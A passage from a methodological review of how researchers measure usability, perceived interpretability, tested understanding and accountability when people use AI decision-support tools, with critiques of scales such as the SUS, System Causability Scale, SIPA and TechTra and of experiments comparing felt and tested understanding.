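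Their data support the usability reading for ordinary software. Across the 166 studies, the total SUS score explained 85% of the variance in average answers to item 9, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the item is part of the total. Most ordinary software gives no advice for users to doubt, so the result may not carry over to decision-support tools. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of confidence by asking separately about operating the tool and about believing its advice.

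When a survey includes both the SUS and a trust scale, similarly worded items can raise the correlation between the two scores, but they don't necessarily make the averages similar. Statistical tests can show how far the scales overlap. For example, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, asked 12 people to rate a system in which AI agents imitate human teams, using all ten SUS items and trust items such as "I am confident in the system".

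| Experience with simulations | People | Usability, 1 to 5 | Trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Expert | 3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The intermediate group found the system the easiest to use but trusted it much less than the novices did. A usability score alone would not have shown this pattern, though the groups are tiny and it may not replicate. The published SUS average of 3.8 also can't be compared directly with 68. If the researchers reversed the even items before averaging, 3.8 corresponds to a SUS score of 25 × (3.8 − 1) = 70.

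### Why an easy tool can give bad advice

Brooke divided usability into effectiveness (whether people complete their tasks, and how well), efficiency (the resources this takes) and satisfaction (how they feel about using the system). The SUS covers people's subjective reactions, so effectiveness, which includes the quality of their decisions, needs a separate measure.

If a hospital replaced the model behind a diagnostic tool with a less accurate one but left the screens unchanged, doctors would have no reason to change their SUS answers unless they noticed the extra errors. Sauro reports that people who saw a website for only five seconds gave SUS scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who spent ten minutes on two tasks. Five seconds is enough to form an impression of a layout, but not to find out whether a tool's advice is right. He also estimates that SUS scores predict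 about 10% of task performance. The link could be even weaker for decision support, where people often don't learn whether their decision was correct.

In several recent studies, tools received good SUS scores even though their advice was doubtful or uneven. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 234 cases in which Turkish courts had asked whether an adult needed a guardian. The most accurate chatbot agreed with a board of medical specialists in 86.3% of cases, but accuracy was only 29.6% for the legal category that covers guardianship because of old age, disability or serious illness. The low accuracy is partly excusable, because the law requires the person to request this kind of guardianship and the case descriptions didn't show whether anyone had. The average SUS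 score was 72.4, above the benchmark, though it came from only two specialists.

In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), ten physicians gave an AI system an average SUS score of 76.8. They adopted 98% of its Western diagnoses but only 32% of its recommendations on medication, and modified most of the rest. A single usability score can't show which kind of advice the physicians found inadequate. The adoption rates don't show whether the advice was right.

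People can find a system easy to use and still reject about half of its suggestions. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026), 18 people sorted posts as relevant or irrelevant to a topic, then compared their labels with an AI model's. They gave the system a high SUS score of 79.7 (95% confidence interval roughly 75 to 84), but after seeing the AI's labels, they still disagreed with 52% of them on average. Nobody established which labels were correct, and participants had written the AI's instructions themselves, so some of the disagreement may be due to poor instructions.

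None of these three results compares SUS scores with the accuracy of users' decisions. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) did score decisions, but they measured ease with the NASA-TLX instead of the SUS. They gave 134 industrial managers either a chatbot or a dashboard for three tasks of increasing difficulty. The chatbot group reported less workload on every task. It also made more accurate decisions on the easiest task (93% of the possible points against 86%), but not on the hardest, where it scored 47% against 50%, a difference small enough to be chance.

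### Why the SUS is still worth including

A usability score can stop researchers from mistaking an interface problem for distrust. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting* (2025), a trial of an AI tool that helps physicians report on electrical tests of nerves and muscles, the physicians rated their trust in its findings at 3.7 out of 5 but its ease of use at 1.7. They blamed an uncomfortable interface and poor integration with their reporting software. If the researchers had only asked whether physicians wanted to keep using the tool, they could have mistaken reluctance for doubt about the AI. The trial used its own questions instead of the SUS, but the SUS would serve the same purpose. The spread of the ratings suggests that very few physicians answered.

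Usability scores also help explain differences between versions of a tool. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared three ways of presenting AI advice to people deciding how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants used the AI differently depending on the version, but their usability ratings, on items adapted from another questionnaire, didn't differ significantly. This makes usability a less likely explanation for the differences in use, though it doesn't prove that the versions were equally usable.

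The SUS is less informative when usability and trust are both low. A frustrating interface may have made people doubt the advice, or bad advice may have lowered their opinion of the whole tool. The score also doesn't identify what to fix. In the scale's original use, researchers followed up a low score by reviewing video recordings of the session to find where people got stuck.

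## How is interpretability asked about, and does feeling informed mean understanding?

People can find a tool easy to use without knowing how it reaches its recommendations. Researchers ask about interpretability to find out whether users know this, but they use the word to mean three different things.

In software that estimates apartment prices, interpretability can be a property of the model. A formula with two inputs and visible weights is simpler than one with eight inputs and hidden weights, regardless of who looks at it. Interpretability can also mean perceived interpretability, which is the user's own impression, or tested understanding, which is what the user can demonstrate, for example by predicting the software's price for another apartment. Only perceived interpretability is self-reported. Someone who agrees with "I understand how this tool works" is reporting a feeling, which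 may be wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that researchers cannot manipulate or measure interpretability directly. They can change the model or its display and measure what people are then able to do. On this view, a design counts as interpretable because of how users behave, not because its designer finds it clear.

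### Four questionnaires on feeling informed

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote an eight-item scale of explanation satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, modelled their ten-item System Causability Scale on the SUS. "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives a user causal understanding.

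Two other questionnaires ask about the system instead of its explanations. The six-item Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale draws on research into how pilots and other operators perceive, understand and predict a situation. *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) tested it on users of two apps. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) defines transparency as users having the information they want. On one of its two ten-item scales, users rate how transparent a product seems, and on the other, how transparent it should be.

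| Scale | Items and answers | Sample item | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation satisfaction | 8, five-point | "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail" | Ratings by 35 experts; a test with 8 volunteers |
| System Causability | 10, five-point | "I did not need support to understand the explanations" | One doctor's answers, as an illustration |
| SIPA | 6, six-point | "The system's information processing was predictable to me" (translated from German) | Surveys of 317 and 230 app users |
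| TechTra, perception | 10, seven-point | "It seems transparent to me how the technological product works" | Three studies, with 191, 23 and 73 people |

The four scales cover different ground.

| Topic | Explanation satisfaction | System Causability | SIPA | TechTra, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How or why the system produces a result | 1 item | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| What information it uses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
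| What it is doing or will do next | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| How accurate it is, or when to trust it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| How to use it and what for | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whether the explanation is clear, complete or convenient | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Most items in the System Causability Scale are about the explanation, including whether it arrived in time and whether the user could change its level of detail. A user could agree with all of these items and still misunderstand the system, because a clear explanation can be incomplete or false. SIPA and TechTra ask whether users feel able to predict the system's behavior, which a researcher can check by having them make predictions.

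The explanation satisfaction scale is widely used, but the evidence for it is limited. Experts at a meeting on explainable AI rated how essential nine candidate items were, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped the one on irrelevant details because many found it confusing. That was the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation, so the final scale, like the S-TIAS, gives high scores to people who agree with everything. The published alpha of 0.86 is also inconsistent with the published average correlation of 0.71 between items. Eight items with that correlation would have an alpha of 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of only 0.43. Both published figures also seem to come from the experts' ratings of the items, not from users rating an explanation.

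Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of, for example, cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. Eight five-point items can add up to at most 40, so the volunteers must have answered a different version of the scale. The result shows at most that very bad explanations get lower scores. Hoffman and colleagues call this a test of discriminant validity, but it doesn't show that satisfaction differs from trust, and one item is about whether the explanation helps the user judge when to trust the tool.

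Holzinger and colleagues published no validation study with their scale. They score it by adding up the ten answers and dividing by 50. In their example, a doctor rated a heart disease risk calculator 43/50 = 0.86. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticises the scale for favouring brevity over validity. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, produced an Italian version and checked it with expert ratings of the items and user interviews. Such checks can show that the questions are relevant and clear, but not that people who score high understand the system.

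The resemblance to the SUS has also misled people about what a good score is. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average response, apparently by dividing the SUS benchmark of 68 by 100. But the two scales convert answers differently. A causability score of 0.68 means an average answer of 5 × 0.68 = 3.4, which gives a SUS score of 25 × (3.4 − 1) = 60. A SUS score of 68 corresponds to an average answer of 3.72, or 0.74 on the causability scale. Even 0.74 would be a benchmark for the usability of ordinary products, not for explanations.

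SIPA has better evidence of reliability, with an alpha of 0.93 among users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 0.91 among Spotify users. It correlated with trust at 0.53 and 0.30. The Spotify users also answered a version in plain language, and the two versions correlated at only 0.52. Correcting for random error raises this to

0.52 / √(0.91 × 0.89) ≈ 0.58

so two wordings of one questionnaire shared about a third of their reliable variance. Schrills and colleagues suspect that the plain items, many of which begin with "I", drew out people's general confidence with technology. Their article prints the same English sentences for both versions, evidently by mistake, so readers can't compare the wordings themselves.

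Only TechTra has evidence from an experiment with more than a handful of people. Participants talked to a robot that guessed their age and identified a flower. For about half of them, the robot explained how it did this. Perceived transparency averaged 4.69 with the explanation and 3.96 without it. However, a hidden operator controlled the robot and took each person's age from a form they had filled in earlier, adding one year. The explanation of how the robot estimated their age was therefore false, but it still made the robot seem more transparent. Ratings were higher on all ten items, including the one on what personal data the robot used.

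This is a problem for anyone who reports the scale's scores as a measure of understanding, but not for the scale itself. Hein and colleagues state that it measures a perception and can't determine whether a technology is actually transparent.

### How researchers test understanding

The most direct test is to have people predict what the model will do in a new case. If m is the model's output and u is the user's guess,

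simulation error = |m − u|

A user who guesses $1.0 million when the model predicts $1.2 million has an error of $200,000. When the answers are categories, researchers count correct predictions and compare the total with the score expected by chance. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked six questions with five options and two with three options, so guessing would give on average 6/5 + 2/3 ≈ 1.9 correct answers out of eight.

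Spotting a model's errors is a different skill from predicting its output. Researchers test it by including cases in which the model is wrong and recording how far people depart from its output, or how often they still decide correctly. This skill is closer to what users of a decision-support tool need. A doctor rarely needs to predict the tool's output, because the screen shows it, but often needs to notice when it is wrong.

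In what-if questions, people see one case with the model's answer and predict its answer to a changed version. For example, they might learn how a model answered "Do all birds fly?" and predict its answer when "all" becomes "some". Researchers ask with and without the explanation, and

gain from the explanation = accuracy with it − accuracy without it

If people predict the model's output correctly 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% of the time with it, the explanation has added 15 percentage points. A gain near zero can mean that the explanation is useless or that people could already predict the model without it.

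Some studies test participants' understanding and also ask them to rate it. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) studied group recommender systems using six test questions and two self-rating statements, including "I understand how the model works to predict the best recommendation for the group". Participants rated the statements before and after the test, but the analysis used only the later ratings.

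### Experiments that separated feeling from knowing

An explanation can make people feel informed without containing information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, borrowed this idea from a study at a library photocopier, where people let someone go ahead of them almost as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one. Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

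Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. Real explanations had a higher median than empty ones on two of the eight questions and the same median on the other six. Behaviour followed a similar pattern. The app recommended a salad for lunch although the mother disliked salad. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

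These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only ten people, all from IT backgrounds. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite effect on behaviour in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, where people judged whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. People tended to go with their own intuition about the songs, whereas few people have an intuition about an algorithm's calorie targets. Whichever result is typical, Eiband and colleagues' advice to compare real explanations with empty ones still applies, because without that comparison a researcher can't tell whether the content of an explanation or its mere presence raised the ratings.

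People also overestimate what they have learned from real explanations. Chromik and colleagues showed lay people a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They shaded a table of loan requests to show how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The 40 participants supervised by video and the 107 working alone online rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

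| When people rated their understanding | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group got 2.66 of the eight predictions right and the supervised group 2.85, slightly better than chance. The questions were hard because most required picking the right one of five risk ranges, and on average people missed by only about one range. Even so, by the end, online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

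Self-ratings fell only when people saw their test results or, in the supervised group, had to put their understanding into words, and not after the test alone. Asking for a self-rating after a test, as in the study of group recommendations, may therefore do little to correct it unless people learn their results. Some of the final drop may be due to disappointment at a low mark rather than better self-knowledge.

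In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that used two or eight inputs and had visible or hidden weights. All versions gave practically the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. As expected, people who saw the two-input model with visible weights were best at predicting its output. They were no more likely to follow it than people who saw the eight-input model with hidden weights, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

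One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights, and therefore the cause of the mistake, corrected it less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. When a later experiment highlighted the odd layout, the difference essentially disappeared, which suggests that seeing the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

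These experiments show that success on one test of understanding doesn't guarantee success on another. Participants didn't rate how well they understood the model, so the experiments are not evidence about self-ratings of understanding. They did rate their confidence in the model's predictions. In the first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the simple visible model than in the complex hidden one (by 0.25 points out of 5) but didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

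*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly compared self-reports with decisions. People judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The 65 people who received explanations saw similar meals of known fat content in one half of the session and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised in the other.

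| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted the explanations with which they caught fewer errors. Their ratings of "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so a researcher couldn't have detected the problem from those ratings. Overall accuracy would have been no more useful, since it works out from the table at about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredient lists when the AI is right three times out of four.

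In a separate experiment from the same work, 183 people predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct) and mostly preferred the similar meals, whereas people in the decision task had the opposite preference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting an AI's decision forces people to study its explanations, while people making their own decisions can skip them. A good score on a prediction test may therefore reflect an understanding that users reach only when they have to, and that they don't get during ordinary work.

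### What language-model explanations change

Charts that explain AI decisions are hard to read, but a language model can describe them in plain words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people such charts for seven scenarios, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. Ratings rose in all seven scenarios. In a statistical analysis, the gain in perceived understanding accounted for part of the gain in trust.

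The study is larger and more varied than Eiband and colleagues', but it leaves their question open because it had no empty text for comparison and didn't test what people had learned. Each participant also saw charts both with and without text, which made it easy to guess what the researchers hoped to find. Understanding and trust were both self-rated, so the link between them could reflect a general liking for the text that raised both ratings.

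People with the least experience of such explanations gained most, but this may not mean they learned more. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites a finding that novices benefit less from explanations than experts and are more prone to illusory satisfaction. The novices' larger gain is therefore the part of the result that most needs a test.

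In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran such a test on the explanations that language models give of their own answers. Earlier research had found that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Hong and Roth showed people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of each question. People predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanation. An explanation can improve tested understanding even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's process, because it may reveal what the model treats as true about the topic.

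The gain depended on how the researchers had changed the question and on who was predicting. When other language models made the predictions instead of people, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model could already predict many answers without an explanation. A single figure for how much an explanation helps therefore depends on the questions and readers tested as much as on the explanation.

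The two 2026 studies revise the older experiments without overturning them. Plain-language explanations can teach people something that a test detects, and they reliably make people feel better informed, but neither study establishes that those who feel better informed learned more. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2023 experiment, suggests where feeling informed and learning are likely to diverge. People found an explanation easy when they had understood what it stated, even if they did badly on questions about what it left out. Fluent text could widen this gap, since it is easy to follow and usually leaves out a great deal.

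### Why felt understanding is still worth asking about

Feeling that they understand a decision can affect what people do, even when they are mistaken. A loan officer who feels that she understands a refusal may pass the stated reason on to the applicant instead of asking for a second opinion. The applicant is more likely to contest a decision that seems unexplained. Hein and colleagues similarly argue, in the context of design, that users who don't notice that they misunderstand a product won't ask for more information, even if they need it. This argument is plausible, but the experiments above didn't follow people for long enough to see whether feeling that they understood a tool led them to use, question or contest it.

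If the argument is right, a high score isn't always good. A tool is more dangerous when its users feel fully informed but fail the test than when they know they are confused, because knowing they are confused gives them a reason to check.

Self-reports can also show what people want to know, which prediction tests can't. In the robot experiment, participants rated their need for transparency at 5.87 out of 7 and the transparency they experienced at 4.30. They most wanted to know how far they could trust the robot (6.45) and what personal data it used (6.22), and were less interested in how it worked (5.26). A designer who relied only on prediction tests might focus on explaining how the robot worked. Ratings of needed and perceived transparency were also practically uncorrelated in all three TechTra studies, so researchers can't infer one from the other.

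Self-reports are not always misleading. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated their understanding higher with any explanation than with none (3.84 versus 3.67) and made more correct decisions (74% versus 68%). But the ratings did not distinguish between two explanations, even though people caught 15 percentage points more of the errors with one than with the other.

Schrills and colleagues recommend comparing SIPA scores with performance to find out whether users misjudge their own awareness. This works best when done separately for each user. Suppose two users both rate their understanding at 6 out of 7, but one predicts seven of eight outputs correctly and the other predicts two. The average rating of 6 and average test score of 4.5 hide this difference. Only comparing each user's rating with their own test score shows which user is likely to accept a wrong recommendation with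 confidence.

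## How is accountability asked about, and whose accountability is it?

Someone who confidently accepts a wrong recommendation may later have to explain why. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviews workplace research on felt accountability, which it describes as people's belief that an audience might evaluate their decision, that they might have to explain it, and that reward or punishment could follow. A doctor can feel accountable for a diagnosis that nobody ever reviews, as long as she thinks somebody might.

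In everyday English, people mix up accountability with responsibility, blame and liability. Suppose a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the lesion-marking software also missed. She is responsible for the reading because it is her job. She is accountable if the hospital can ask her to explain it and can act on her answer. Her colleagues blame her if they think she was careless, and the hospital is liable if a court can make it pay the patient. One of these can apply without another. For example, a hospital may have to pay even though nobody was careless.

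Hall and colleagues distinguish accountability from responsibility because accountability involves an outside audience, but they note that some researchers use the two words interchangeably and that many treat responsibility as a part of accountability. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, observes that use of the term "accountability" also varies widely in discussions of AI.

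### One word, three questions

A survey item on accountability can be about the person using the tool, the tool's supplier, or how responsibility is divided between them. The items and average answers in the table are invented for illustration. The example is about doctors at a hospital that changes one feature of its diagnostic tool. Before the change, a hospital committee asks the doctor to explain each serious error. Afterwards, a button in the tool sends the case to the supplier, which has to explain the error instead.

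| What the answer describes | Illustrative item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt accountability of the user | "I may have to justify this decision to someone who can penalise me" (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Perceived accountability of the supplier | "The supplier has to answer for this tool's mistakes" (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Share of responsibility | "If this decision is wrong, what percentage of the responsibility is yours?" | 60% | 35% |

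The doctors expect to answer for much less than before, and they expect the supplier to answer for more. A researcher who averaged the two agreement items would report an accountability score of 3.0 both times and wrongly conclude that the button had changed nothing.

When respondents divide responsibility for an error into percentages, the shares must add up to 100, so the doctor's share can fall only if someone else's rises. Accountability doesn't have to be divided this way, because a hospital can demand a full explanation of the same error from both the doctor and the supplier. Respondents may also be thinking of who caused the error or who was at fault, so their answers may not show whom they expect to explain it.

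An item such as "There is clear accountability for decisions made with this tool" does not specify who is accountable. Two people could agree with it for different reasons, one because she expects to be held accountable herself and the other because he thinks the supplier will be.

### Scales written for employees

According to Hall and colleagues, the most common scale of felt accountability seems to be the eight-item one by Hochwarter and colleagues. The table is grouped by content.

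| Topic | Items, shortened |
|---|---|
| Having to explain | Often have to explain why I do certain things |
| Accountability in so many words | Very accountable for my actions; accountable to top management for all my decisions |
| Scrutiny and consequences | Will hear from top management if things go wrong; others closely scrutinise my efforts |
| Importance of one's work | My group's success rests on me; many people's jobs depend on me; my efforts are very important |

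Hall and colleagues object that only one item is directly about having to give an explanation, so the scale seems to measure felt responsibility more than accountability. The owner of a small company could agree strongly with all three items on importance without being accountable to anyone. Two other items mention top management, with whom most employees of larger organisations have little direct contact. A nurse who regularly has to justify her decisions to a ward manager could truthfully disagree with both.

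The published alpha of 0.73 implies a low average correlation between the items:

r̄ = 0.73 / (8 − 7 × 0.73) = 0.73 / 2.89 ≈ 0.25

The corresponding figure for the three S-TIAS items was 0.92. The items on the accountability scale are far from paraphrases of one another, so shortening that scale is much riskier. Three typical items would have an alpha of about 0.50, and what the score measured would depend heavily on which three the researcher kept.

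Kuo, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *When can felt accountability promote innovative work behavior*, translated the items into Chinese and first gave them to 202 employees of eight companies in China and Taiwan, together with three items on how carefully people think about their work. A model with separate factors for accountability and careful thinking had a CFI of 0.91 and an RMSEA of 0.09. Both values miss the usual criteria for good fit (0.95 and 0.06), although Kuo and colleagues call them acceptable. The accountability scale had an alpha of 0.80 among 120 employees of fitness centres in Taipei.

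Han and Perry's 2020 scale for public employees instead splits accountability into five dimensions with three items each. *Çalışan Hesap Verebilirliği Ölçeğinin Türkçeye Uyarlanması* (Yıkılmaz and Sürücü, 2021) adapts the scale for Turkey and reports an alpha of 0.88 for the original. The examples below are translations from the Turkish version.

| Dimension | What the person expects | Example |
|---|---|---|
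| Attributability | Others can trace an action to them | If I make a mistake, I get caught |
| Observability | Others can see what they do | People outside the organisation can easily detect my mistakes |
| Evaluability | Others judge their work by some standard | My organisation carefully evaluates the results of my work |
| Answerability | They have to give reasons | I can't make excuses to avoid responsibility for a failure |
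| Consequentiality | Reward or punishment follows | If I perform well, I get a reward |

Yıkılmaz and Sürücü surveyed 283 public employees in the province of Kocaeli. They dropped three of the 15 items because they fitted more than one dimension. For the remaining 12, a five-factor model fitted well (CFI 0.965, RMSEA 0.057) and a one-factor model fitted badly (CFI 0.662, RMSEA 0.161). They used the same 283 people to choose the items and test the structure, so the good fit still needs confirmation in a new sample. Scores were stable over three weeks, with a correlation of 0.90 among 52 people who answered twice.

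Answerability, the core of most definitions of accountability, was measured worst. Its factor explained only 35% of the variance in its three items on average, compared with 76% for consequentiality. One of the three items is about always having to follow strict policies or procedures, which someone can do without ever giving a reason. Both remaining consequentiality items are about rewards, so that part of the Turkish version has no item on punishment.

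Scoring the dimensions separately would still be useful in a test of a decision-support tool. Software that logs every click makes decisions easier to trace and observe, but that doesn't mean anyone will ask the user for reasons. The log alone could raise an average over all five dimensions.

Two other scales were built for employees. *Individual Accountability in Organizations* (Baur, Frink and colleagues, 2018) introduces a three-factor scale of the same name. People with high scores tended to be more conscientious, to think better of themselves and to be less anxious. By contrast, Hall and colleagues cite several studies in which people who felt more accountable reported more tension and exhaustion at work. The scales may therefore measure different things, and they could give a researcher opposite impressions of whether a tool puts users under pressure. Because scores correlate with personality,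 two groups of users can also score differently before either has seen the tool.

The other scale, in *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability* (2021), measures whether employees regard the person they answer to as legitimate and expert. Its developers tested it on two samples of Dutch public employees. That person's expertise could matter a great deal with AI, because a doctor has less reason to prepare a careful justification for a committee that cannot tell whether overruling the tool was sensible.

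The employees in the Chinese and Turkish studies were describing their jobs as a whole, so their answers are evidence about the scales for that use, not for a single decision made with AI advice. If doctors tried two versions of a tool and answered Hochwarter and colleagues' items after each, most answers would probably be the same, because the importance of a doctor's work doesn't depend on the layout of a screen. Hall and colleagues also point out that most people say they are accountable when asked, and some may say so because it is the respectable answer. As with the TIAS, high scores could then hide a difference between two designs.

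### Accountability of the algorithm

Shin and Park (2019), in *Role of fairness, accountability, and transparency in algorithmic affordance*, studied people who use algorithm-based services rather than employees. They combined surveys with interpretive methods and found that perceptions of fairness, accountability and transparency were linked to trust. Their study is closer to decision support than a questionnaire about one's job, but some algorithm-based services involve no professional decision. Users' perception of the algorithm's accountability also cannot be used as a measure of their own. A loan officer may think that the developer of a scoring tool would have to answer for its errors, and therefore feel less need to justify following it.

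The link between accountability and trust is hard to interpret. Users may trust a service because they think somebody answers for it, or they may assume somebody does because they trust it. Hall and colleagues describe a theory in which trust replaces accountability, because people demand fewer explanations from those they trust. They knew of no study that had tested it. If the theory applies to AI, a hospital that comes to trust a tool may stop asking doctors why they followed it, and felt accountability would fall as trust rose.

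### Creating accountability in an experiment

Researchers can also create accountability instead of asking about it. They tell a random half of participants that they will have to justify their decisions, tell the other half that they won't, and compare what the two groups do. Random assignment matters because people who already feel accountable may differ from others in conscientiousness or experience.

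In one field experiment in Hall and colleagues' review, white sales managers judged similar résumés from applicants described as African-American or white. Managers who did not have to account for their recommendations were more likely to recommend the white applicant. Managers who had to account for them were more likely to rate African-American applicants more positively. Accountability changed the judgements, although the managers may partly have been responding to what they thought their audience wanted to see.

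The effect of an accountability instruction also depends on when people receive it and what they know about the audience. Drawing on a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, Hall and colleagues report that people typically think more carefully if they are told, before making a decision, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience prefers tend to pick whatever is easiest to defend. People who find out only after the decision that they must answer for it look for ways to justify it.

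The easiest way to defend a decision made with a decision-support tool may be to say that the tool recommended it. If doctors know that their hospital wants them to follow the software, making them more accountable could therefore lead them to accept more wrong recommendations. They might accept fewer if the hospital visibly values well-argued disagreement.

Researchers at Saarland University and the University of Freiburg varied how accountable people were for choosing an AI system. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to imagine selecting a system for medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The options were a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85% accuracy, and a non-transparent one with 95% accuracy. About half the participants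 read that they alone were responsible for the choice and had to be able to justify it. The rest read that their choice would only feed into the final decision and that they wouldn't have to justify it.

In the main analysis, accountable participants leaned towards accuracy. Their odds of choosing a more accurate and less transparent system were 1.45 times as high as in the other group (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.03). If 50% of people would otherwise choose the most accurate system, odds 1.45 times as high correspond to

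1.45 / (1 + 1.45) ≈ 59%

But at the end of the study, 106 participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the researchers had asked them to feel accountable. Without these participants, the effect was no longer significant, and the researchers decided not to interpret it.

That caution is reasonable, but the study is weak evidence that accountability has no effect. Both groups read instructions to choose conscientiously, so someone in the group without accountability could sensibly have answered that they were supposed to feel accountable. Removing such people shrinks the sample and undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. More importantly, the instruction mentioned no audience or consequences, and participants were anonymous people from a recruitment website who earned £1.20. By Hall and colleagues' definition, most of them had little to feel accountable for.

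Hunsicker and colleagues originally expected accountable people to prefer transparency, but later pointed out that participants had to justify only their choice of system, not the decisions the system would make. "It makes the fewest mistakes" is a good reason to buy a system but a poor answer to a rejected job applicant who asks why. A manager who expected to give that answer might choose differently. An instruction to "justify your decision" therefore needs to specify which decision.

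The researchers also asked two questions to check whether the instruction had worked, one of which was how concerned people had been about a possible bad decision. Concern is a plausible sign of accountability, but a doctor who will never have to answer for a case may be just as concerned for the patient. The trust ratings would not have helped either, since they were practically uncorrelated with the instruction (correlation 0.03).

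### Who should answer, and to whom

Experiments can also vary who is accountable and to whom. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked 978 people in China to imagine that an AI system would calculate their welfare payment and that staff at the social security office would confirm the amount. The description varied who had to give an account of the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials operating it) and who could demand one (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each person read three of the nine combinations and rated trust, acceptance and fairness from 1 to 7.

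| Comparison | Difference in trust | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| People rather than the AI system give the account | +0.10 | 0.03 |
| Officials rather than developers give it | +0.30 | 0.15 |
| Citizens rather than political leaders demand it | +0.12 | 0.09 |
| Experts rather than citizens demand it | −0.18 | −0.13 |

The results for acceptance and fairness were similar, except that developers scored no better than the AI system on fairness. Wang and colleagues had expected experts to score better than citizens, because experts can understand the technology. The researchers suggest that people in China may associate experts with the government, in which case the result might not hold elsewhere.

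All the differences are small, likely in part because nothing went wrong in the story. Wang and colleagues expect larger effects after a real failure, which is plausible but untested here. Participant selection is also a concern, since the researchers excluded 578 of 1,672 recruits for failing to identify who gave and who demanded the account. Many ordinary readers evidently don't distinguish the two roles, even just after reading a text in which both are named. A survey item that says only that "the AI is accountable" leaves respondents to fill in both roles themselves.

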